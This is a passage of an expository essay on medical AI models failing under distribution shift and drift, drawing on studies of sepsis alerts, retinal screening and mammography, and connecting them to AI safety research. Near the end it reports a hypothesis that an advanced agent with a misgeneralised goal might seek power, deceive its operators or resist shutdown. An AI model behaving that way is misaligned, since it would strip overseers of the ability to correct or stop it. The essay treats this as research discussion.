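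Time since arrival is probably another reason for the gap. Most sepsis began within 12 hours of arrival, and scores were highest early on. When scores from different hours are compared, the model gains an advantage by scoring new arrivals higher, just as the network gained one on the pooled pneumonia test by identifying the hospital. Tuttle and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing patients at the same point in their stay. Dutta and colleagues obtained 0.84 for individual predictions over an eight-hour window, but they used a locally trained model and a different method, so the difference between 0.84 and 0.62 does not measure the benefit of local training.

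Which figure matters depends on how staff use the alarm. A team that keeps a daily list of patients to watch needs to know whether the model will flag a patient at some point. The hourly figures are more relevant to a nurse who has to respond to each alert. Many hospitals silence further alerts for some hours after the first, and when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53. An early false alert could then suppress a later, useful one.

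None of these studies of the second version measured deaths or other effects on patients' health. A trial at MetroHealth, *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration using a provider and pharmacist facing sepsis early warning system* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), came closer. It randomly assigned emergency patients to usual care or to care with a sepsis warning that also went to a pharmacist. Patients received antibiotics faster because of the warning. An alarm with many false positives can still help if someone is ready to act on it, but this result from one emergency department is weak evidence about hundreds of other hospitals.

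### Retinal photographs in Thai clinics

Google's retinal system is a deep network that grades photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels that can cause blindness. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program* (2019), Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues tested it on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them good enough to grade. It caught 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders, but its specificity was slightly lower (96% against 98%).

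That last condition did not hold in the clinics. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed staff at 11 Thai clinics, where nurses took the photographs. In the first six months of use, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) because their quality was too low to grade.

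Lighting was a major cause of rejected images. The pupil has to be wide for a clear photograph, which requires a dark room, but only two of the 11 clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken. Nurses also had many patients to photograph in a short time. Some rejected images had only a small blur or dark area, and nurses were frustrated when the system refused photographs they thought a person could read. They could retake the photograph or refer the patient to a specialist, but a referral meant a long journey and a day off work for some people. Slow internet connections added to the delays, because each image had to reach a remote server before the system could grade it.

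This was a covariate shift, since the clinics' photographs were darker and blurrier than those in the retrospective test, but there is no sign that a shortcut caused the problem. The network's quality check rejected these images, so it gave no diagnosis rather than a wrong one. Rejecting an unreadable photograph is safer than grading it as healthy, and staff notice a rejection immediately, whereas they get no such warning when a network relies on a scanner's signature. The rejections meant extra work for nurses and extra trips for patients. Beede and colleagues documented these burdens but did not measure whether anyone lost sight because of a delay.

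Two years later, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reported the system's accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites. For retinopathy severe enough to threaten sight, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for retina specialists who read the same photographs. The system therefore remained accurate with images from real clinics, and the difficulties that Beede and colleagues saw came mostly from getting usable images to it. The study did not follow patients long enough to show whether screening with the system preserved more people's sight.

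### Mammography in Sweden and Germany

The best evidence that a diagnostic network can help patients in routine use comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software estimated each woman's risk and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. One radiologist read each low-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one.

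Earlier results showed that screening detected more cancers in the AI group, with 44% less reading work for radiologists (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*). But the extra detections could include slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble. For the final results, published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening.

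| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 81% | 74% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

These counts come from Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*. The trial shows that the interval cancer rate with AI was not meaningfully worse, even though radiologists did far less reading. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) describes this result more accurately than news reports that emphasised the 12% reduction in interval cancers. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could explain the reduction.

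AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives or may lead to treatment that some women did not need, and longer follow-up is needed to find out. Kristina Lång, the trial's lead researcher, told The Straits Times that researchers use interval cancers as a substitute for deaths because deaths take so long to measure (*AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*).

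The MASAI trial is weaker evidence about distribution shift than its size suggests, because it used one AI system and one type of mammography machine within one national programme, with mostly experienced radiologists. Its randomised comparison shows that the AI worked in that setting, but not that it would work on other equipment.

The German PRAIM study tested a wider range of conditions. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports data on 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. The software, from the German company Vara, marked 56.7% of the examinations as normal. It rated a small number as highly suspicious. For these, it showed an alert only if the radiologist had judged the images normal, prompting a second look at a particular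 spot.

Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The share of women called back for more tests was about the same (37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without).

Unlike MASAI, PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and they used it more often for examinations the software had marked as normal. The women in the AI group were thus less likely to have cancer, and the researchers had to adjust for this. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. The result depends on the adjustment being right, although it barely changed when Eisemann and colleagues used other methods.

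More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. For invasive cancer, the increase was 7.8%, which chance could explain (confidence interval −4.3% to 21.3%). The published results cover detection and recalls, not interval cancers or deaths, so PRAIM cannot yet show how many women benefited.

### Why mammography software held up across sites

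Uniform equipment may have helped in Sweden, but PRAIM's success with machines from five manufacturers suggests it is not essential. German screening is standardised in other ways. A binding national guideline requires the same four views of the breasts for every woman, which leaves less room for variation than there is in a busy Thai clinic with no dark room.

Varied training data is another plausible cause. According to Telegraph India, the developers of the Swedish trial's software had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. But the trial did not compare it with software trained on data from fewer sources. Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs an Indian radiology AI company, doubts that the results would apply in India without new tests, because image quality there varies greatly between urban and rural hospitals.

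In PRAIM, the radiologists mainly filtered the examinations that the software flagged as suspicious. The software prompted them to reconsider 2,233 examinations, and they agreed to do so in 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had marked as normal. When the researchers simulated leaving all examinations marked as normal unread, the detection rate was still 16.7% higher than without AI. On average, the higher detection rate therefore did not depend on radiologists catching cancers that the software missed, but such catches would matter more at a site where the software worked badly.

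The disease itself may also be part of the explanation. Biopsies confirm breast cancer, and their results mean much the same at every hospital, whereas the sepsis model's AUC changed with the definition of sepsis. Women also come to screening without symptoms, so their images should contain few traces of treatment or urgent care, and therefore fewer of the shortcuts that affected the pneumothorax and hip-fracture models. No study has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, the same software should perform worse in clinics that see women who already have a lump.

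### Drift over time at the same hospital

A model can lose accuracy without moving to a new hospital. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb et al., 2026) lists changes in laboratory equipment, patients, coding and medical practice as causes, and states that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated once in use.

The pandemic changed hospitals' patients within weeks. *Quantification of sepsis model alerts in 24 US hospitals before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) found that daily alerts from the first Epic model rose 43% around the arrival of COVID-19, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The extra alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had postponed routine operations and the remaining patients were probably sicker. But the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts, according to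 *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021).

When conditions change little, a model's performance may be stable for a while. Dutta and colleagues calculated the second version's weekly AUC from March to August 2024 and detected no drift, although it was trained on data from early 2023. Their model ran silently, so it could not influence the doctors. An active alarm can change the data used to judge it. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the research definition of sepsis, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the second version went live, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely at their four sites.

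Google's mammography system in the British National Health Service is the clearest example of slow drift. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested it on mammograms from 115,973 women screened in 2015 and 2016 and followed for 39 months. It caught 54.1% of all cancers, including those that emerged later, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). In 2023 the researchers ran it at 12 London screening sites in two services, without letting it affect anyone's care.

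The researchers had set the thresholds using the older images. On the new images, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the thresholds, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC for cancers found at screening was 0.98 in both periods, so the system still ranked the women as well as before. But its scores had shifted upwards, so the old thresholds flagged too many of them.

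Newer machines may be partly responsible. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer Hologic scanner model and 6.3% of those whose images came from an older Hologic model. The women attending and the human readers' results also differed between the two periods, so the scanner is unlikely to be the whole cause. Nobody was harmed, because the system was running silently. If it had been making decisions, the first two weeks would have brought many unnecessary recalls or much extra work for the radiologists who settle disagreements.

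Kelly and colleagues could correct the recall rate quickly because measuring it requires no diagnoses. A loss of sensitivity is much harder to notice. The London sites found only 73 cancers among 9,266 women, so a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would have meant about seven more missed cancers spread across 12 sites. Results also varied considerably from week to week. Some cancers that both the software and the radiologists miss are found only at the next screening, which in Britain is three years later.

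## Why these failures count as a safety problem

AI safety researchers warned that machine-learning systems could fail silently on unfamiliar data two years before Zech and colleagues published their pneumonia study.

### Where AI safety researchers placed the problem

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) named robustness to distributional change as one of five practical research problems. One of their examples is a classifier that gives a wrong medical diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for human inspection. They want models to often perform well on new data, and they want a way to tell when a model is performing badly so that a person can step in.

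They were wary of a standard correction for covariate shift, which gives each training image x the weight p\*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀ is the distribution of images in training and p\* the distribution in use. The correction assumes that a given image warrants the same diagnosis in both places, and nobody can test this without labels from the new site. If the assumption is wrong, the model can fail silently. The weights also become enormous for images that were very rare in training, and a new scanner may produce many of those.

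*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment (building models that pursue human values) and systemic safety (wider risks such as cyberattacks). Medical AI failures across hospitals belong mainly to robustness and monitoring. Under monitoring, the paper calls for detectors that catch unusual inputs with few false alarms, and for probabilities that stay calibrated on unfamiliar data. It warns that without these, people may defer to a model when they should override it.

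However, Hendrycks and colleagues define safety research with an emphasis on long-term risks, rare events, and problems that will get harder as models improve. A new scanner is not a rare event, and it is unclear whether better models make the problem worse. These failures therefore fit their list of problems better than their definition of safety research.

The most official statement, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), is narrower still because it covers only general-purpose AI, which excludes a network built to read mammograms. It does list failure on unfamiliar inputs as a reliability problem, for instance when a model misclassifies an image because the lighting has changed. It concludes that no combination of methods yet ensures the high reliability that critical domains require. It also cites a study in which general-purpose models gave potentially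 harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

### Detecting failure without labels

Hospitals could detect a model's failures without waiting for confirmed diagnoses if software could flag unfamiliar images or estimate the model's accuracy from unlabelled ones. Methods for both exist, but they have performed poorly in tests with strong spurious correlations.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained networks to tell waterbirds from land birds. They varied the share of birds that appeared against the matching background, from 50% (no link) to 90%. They then tested whether a detector based on the networks' outputs could pick out pictures without birds. They set the detector to accept 95% of bird pictures as familiar. The table gives the share of birdless pictures that it wrongly accepted.

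| Birds on matching background | Empty landscapes missed | Unrelated pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 19% |
| 70% | 74% | 37% |
| 90% | 74% | 51% |

The unrelated pictures came from three collections, including one of house-number photographs, and the last column averages the results across all three. The landscapes were harder to detect because they contained the water or land that the networks had learned to associate with birds. On average, the networks classified 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds.

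Detectors that examine the internal representation did far better on the unrelated pictures. At the 70% setting, one missed only 0.8% of them, but it still missed 69% of the landscapes because a familiar background produces a familiar representation. A medical equivalent might be an X-ray that shows a disease absent from the training data, taken on a scanner that the network associates with pneumonia.

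The experiment used pictures of birds, and its unfamiliar pictures showed a new kind of object rather than the same disease at a new hospital. The rise from 60% to 74% is also only slightly larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which is about 12 points. The rise for unrelated pictures is clearer.

Estimating accuracy without labels is closer to what a hospital needs. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. For each dataset, they ranked the models by estimated accuracy and by true accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The table shows results for five of the methods on artificially corrupted photographs and on two medical datasets.

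| Basis of the estimate | Corrupted photographs | Camelyon17 | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of confident predictions | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Agreement between models | 0.99 | −0.64 | −0.53 |
| Stability under small image changes | 0.82 | −0.51 | −0.79 |
| Match with expected label frequencies | 0.99 | 0.67 | −0.85 |
| Separation of predicted classes | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Average of all ten methods | 0.75 | 0.19 | −0.25 |

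CheXpert had the lowest average of the 29 datasets. With a negative correlation, a hospital that chose the model with the best estimate would tend to get one of the worse models. Agreement between models is unreliable when they share a shortcut, because they then make the same mistakes. Confidence is also unreliable, because a network can be very confident when a shortcut points to the wrong diagnosis.

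Unlike Camelyon17, the CheXpert test does not involve a real change of hospital. Its test group consisted of sick women, a group that the models handled badly. This choice also distorts the method based on label frequencies, which relies on the usual mix of sick and healthy patients. The method gives a poor estimate to a model that correctly calls everyone in this group sick.

Yu, Li and colleagues attribute the failures on such subgroups to spurious correlations. To test this, they applied five of the methods to single categories of drawings and photographs, which also had only one label each but no strong spurious correlation. The average correlations were 0.64 to 0.79. Having only one label therefore doesn't explain all of the failures, although drawings differ from X-rays in many other ways.

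The method based on class separation worked on both medical datasets. But its correlation was −0.85 on a collection of online comments, so a hospital could not assume it would work on new data.

Hospitals can more easily detect that their images have changed, as Roschewitz and colleagues did. But a difference in distribution does not establish that a system has failed, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, points out. The effect depends on which features changed and whether the system relied on them. If an alarm went off at every harmless software update, staff would soon start to ignore it.

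### When doctors follow a wrong output

Most diagnostic software advises a doctor, who could in principle catch its errors. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own judgement or other evidence, weakens this protection. Bengio and colleagues describe research that found this bias in aviation and other monitoring tasks, where people overlooked problems the system had not flagged and acted on its incorrect advice.

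In a randomised experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task that did not involve diagnosing patients. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Abdelqader and colleagues cite experimental work on mammograms in which incorrect AI suggestions swayed radiologists at every level of experience, and inexperienced ones most.

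A hypothetical example shows how this could make a useful program harmful. Suppose 100 patients have a collapsed lung and no chest drain, and a doctor working alone would find 80 of them. A network that relies partly on drains flags only 55, and the doctor confirms all of these. If the software doesn't affect her own reading, she also finds 80% of the other 45, or 36, for a total of 91. But if the lack of a flag leads her to dismiss half of those 36, the total falls to 73, fewer than she would have found alone. The software does harm once she dismisses more than 11 of the 36, or about 31%.

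The true percentage is unknown, and doctors do not always defer to the software. In the German mammography study, radiologists declined more than half of the software's prompts to reconsider an examination. Doctors may also ignore good advice. Abdelqader and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which physicians with access to a language model reasoned no better than physicians using conventional resources, although the model alone outperformed both groups. Bengio and colleagues note that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the software's design and whether people are accountable for the decision.

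Software design could therefore reduce the problem. A hospital could have doctors record their own reading before the software shows its result, or occasionally insert a known error to test whether they notice. Bengio and colleagues mention such "reliance drills" as a proposal, not a proven method.

### One product at many hospitals

Software can repeat an error everywhere it is used, whereas a radiologist's bad habit affects patients at only one or a few hospitals. Abdelqader and colleagues give the example of a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict future costs as a substitute for future medical need. Black patients had incurred lower costs than equally ill patients of other groups, largely because they had less access to care, so the program underestimated their need.

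The problem here was a badly chosen label, cost, rather than a distribution shift. A test at another hospital could have missed it by confirming that the program predicted costs well there too. Shortcuts that come from ordinary care, such as relying on chest drains, also recur across hospitals. A product that relies on scanner signatures fails at some hospitals and works at others, so its errors are less uniform but harder to predict from experience elsewhere.

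Shared errors also weaken second opinions. If two independent readers each miss 10% of cancers, both miss the same cancer only 1% of the time. Two hospitals that rely on the same software could both miss the same 10%. The actual difference is smaller, because all readers find faint tumours difficult and so their errors are not independent. Separate products built on one foundation model may also share errors, because they may all inherit its hospital signature. Bengio and colleagues say that AI agents built on a shared model could fail together in this way, but that there is little evidence from systems in use.

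When hospitals share a product, the manufacturer can also correct a flaw everywhere with one update once someone finds it. Local retraining reduces this advantage, because each hospital then has a different model that may need a different correction.

### Checks before and after sale

Abdelqader and colleagues report an analysis of AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found that the agency had authorised most of them based on retrospective studies at a single site. Public information about the patients, performance and possible failures was limited. Such studies don't test the device at other hospitals and cannot show whether doctors follow its mistakes.

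Much health AI does not go through even this process, because it falls outside conventional regulation. Abdelqader and colleagues argue that the rules for tools that are regulated suit devices that stay the same after sale, whereas some models change. The FDA can now authorise a plan for future changes together with the device, which lets the manufacturer make the planned updates without a new application. This could make it easier to correct a drifting model, but someone still has to notice the drift. Likewise, a recall begins only after somebody has connected a pattern of errors with the software.

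The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifetime. As adopted, it treats most AI medical devices that need outside certification as high-risk, but these requirements do not yet apply to them. The Act also leaves much of the meaning of "appropriate" to technical standards. A developer could report high accuracy from an internal test, but whether that met the requirement would depend on how closely the standard required test data to match data from the hospitals where the device is used.

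After a model is sold, most of the work of monitoring and recalibrating it falls to hospitals. Abdelqader and colleagues say this work is rarely funded and even less often required. Responsibility is also unclear. Vendors disclaim it in their terms of service, hospitals point to the vendor's certification, and the doctor who signs the order remains accountable but cannot inspect the model.

For diagnostic suggestions and risk alerts, the review recommends local validation, mandatory human review, a record of how staff used the output, monitoring by subgroup and a way to report errors. It also advises hospitals to track how often doctors override the tool. Hospitals can detect a sudden rise in overrides without waiting for confirmed diagnoses, and it could be an early sign of trouble. But if doctors tend to follow wrong outputs, the override rate may stay low while accuracy falls.

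### The link to goal misgeneralisation

Researchers who study advanced AI agents worry about a related failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with agents trained by trial and error to earn a reward. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

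*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal despite a correct reward, from goal misspecification, in which the training objective itself fails to capture what people want. The asthma model is closer to misspecification, because its labels recorded who died under normal care, but the hospital needed to know who would be in danger without that care. The chest-drain network is closer to goal misgeneralisation. Its developers wanted it to find collapsed lungs and mostly labelled them correctly, but the presence of a drain also predicted many of those labels.

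In both fields, two rules fit the training data equally well, and the model may learn the easier one. More varied training can help. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Diagnostic models are harder to fix this way. A fifth of the pneumothorax cases tested by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had no drain, and if the training images were similar, counterexamples were ten times as common as in the game. A likely reason is that the coin always determines the reward, whereas signs of a collapsed lung can be faint, so a drain provides extra evidence.

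Whether these failures count as goal misgeneralisation depends on the definition. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, apply the term when a model is capable of the intended task in a new setting but its behaviour fits a different task. They count a model as capable if a little further training is enough to make it do the task well, and they don't require it to contain a goal or a desire. A network that detects chest drains could qualify if retraining its last layer were enough to make it detect collapsed lungs in patients without drains. Langosco and colleagues agree that unreliable features cause a similar problem in ordinary classifiers, but think that capabilities and goals are difficult to separate in those models.

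Many hospital failures fit neither account. If a new scanner hides a small lesion, the network can no longer find it, but it is not pursuing anything else. Shah, Varma and colleagues produced a comparable failure by turning an agent's view of its surroundings upside down, which left it stuck.

The same agent shows why goal misgeneralisation may be worse. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a guide that always went the wrong way. The agent followed this guide and collected one penalty after another, even though it received information about the points it was losing. An agent that did nothing would have scored about zero. A diagnostic network can also do worse than guessing, as one COVID-19 network did, but it only scores each image. It does not plan or take further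 actions, so the harm depends on how doctors and hospitals use the score.

The remedies may differ as well. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), an agent that better predicts the effects of its actions may fail less often through incompetence but pursue a wrong goal more effectively. Measures that normally improve generalisation could then be useless or harmful.

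Langosco and colleagues suggest that a highly advanced agent with the wrong goal might seek power, deceive its operators or prevent them from shutting it down. They support this with theoretical work, but their own experiments used simple games. Hospital studies add evidence from real data that a high test score is not enough to tell which rule a model has learned, but they are not evidence that future agents will seek power or deceive anyone.

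### Objections

Some of this work is ordinary quality control. Hospitals already calibrate machines, audit laboratories and investigate errors, and external tests and local thresholds extend those practices. Aviation safety also consists largely of inspection and testing, so calling this work quality control does not make it unimportant. Quality control also requires measurement, and missed cancers take far longer to count than the recalls that researchers monitored in London. Hendrycks and colleagues add that developers can often fix conventional software by patching the faulty line, but they cannot repair a neural network this way.

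Another objection, that the harm is limited and reversible, is only partly supported. None of the studies of shortcuts described here traced a death or injury to one, but most of them used stored images, so they could not have found such a case. The evidence therefore shows neither that injury is widespread nor that patients are safe. Once someone has found the error, a hospital can protect future patients by switching the model off, as Michigan did with its sepsis alarm, but this cannot always reverse the harm to patients whose diagnosis came too late.

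Local validation would answer many of the concerns, and a hospital learns more from testing a product on its own patients than from any published AUC, but the test requires many patients. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points either way, a hospital needs about 140 sick patients. At a prevalence of 1%, that means 14,000 consecutive patients with confirmed diagnoses. If a fifth of pneumothorax patients have no drain, the hospital needs about 700 pneumothorax cases to measure sensitivity equally well in that group. Hospitals can collect known cases from their archives instead, but archives contain fewer of the cases that everybody missed. Archived cases also come from older equipment, so the hospital would have to repeat the test after a major change.

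Human performance varies between sites too. The first human readers' recall rates differed more, in relative terms, between the two London screening services than the software's did before the researchers changed its thresholds, though differences between the women screened may explain some of this. Abdelqader and colleagues also note that dermatologists, like the models trained on their labels, do less well on images of darker skin. The fair comparison is therefore between care with and without the software, and software that fails at some hospitals could still improve care overall. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless see reasons to treat AI errors differently, including their potential scale, the difficulty of predicting them and users' tendency to trust confident answers. Hospitals also have much more experience with the mistakes of tired or inexperienced doctors than with the ways a neural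 network fails after a software update.

The hardest objection is that safety researchers might do more good by working on the risk that AI could one day escape human control than by working on medical AI. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree widely about whether outcomes such as human extinction are plausible. Progress on distribution shift between hospitals also might not reduce the larger risk, because *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* finds no general relation between the size of a distribution shift and the risk of catastrophe.

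*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a survey of both fields, argues that methods for handling particular causes of shift can serve particular safety goals, and that researchers can adapt some methods from each field for use in the other. This is a reason to expect shared benefits, though not a measurement of them. Work on medical AI may also take less effort away from controlling advanced AI agents than it seems to, because the radiologists, hospital statisticians and device regulators who do much of it could not easily switch. A machine-learning researcher could work on either problem, and her choice depends largely on how likely she thinks a loss of control is, which she cannot estimate from hospital studies.
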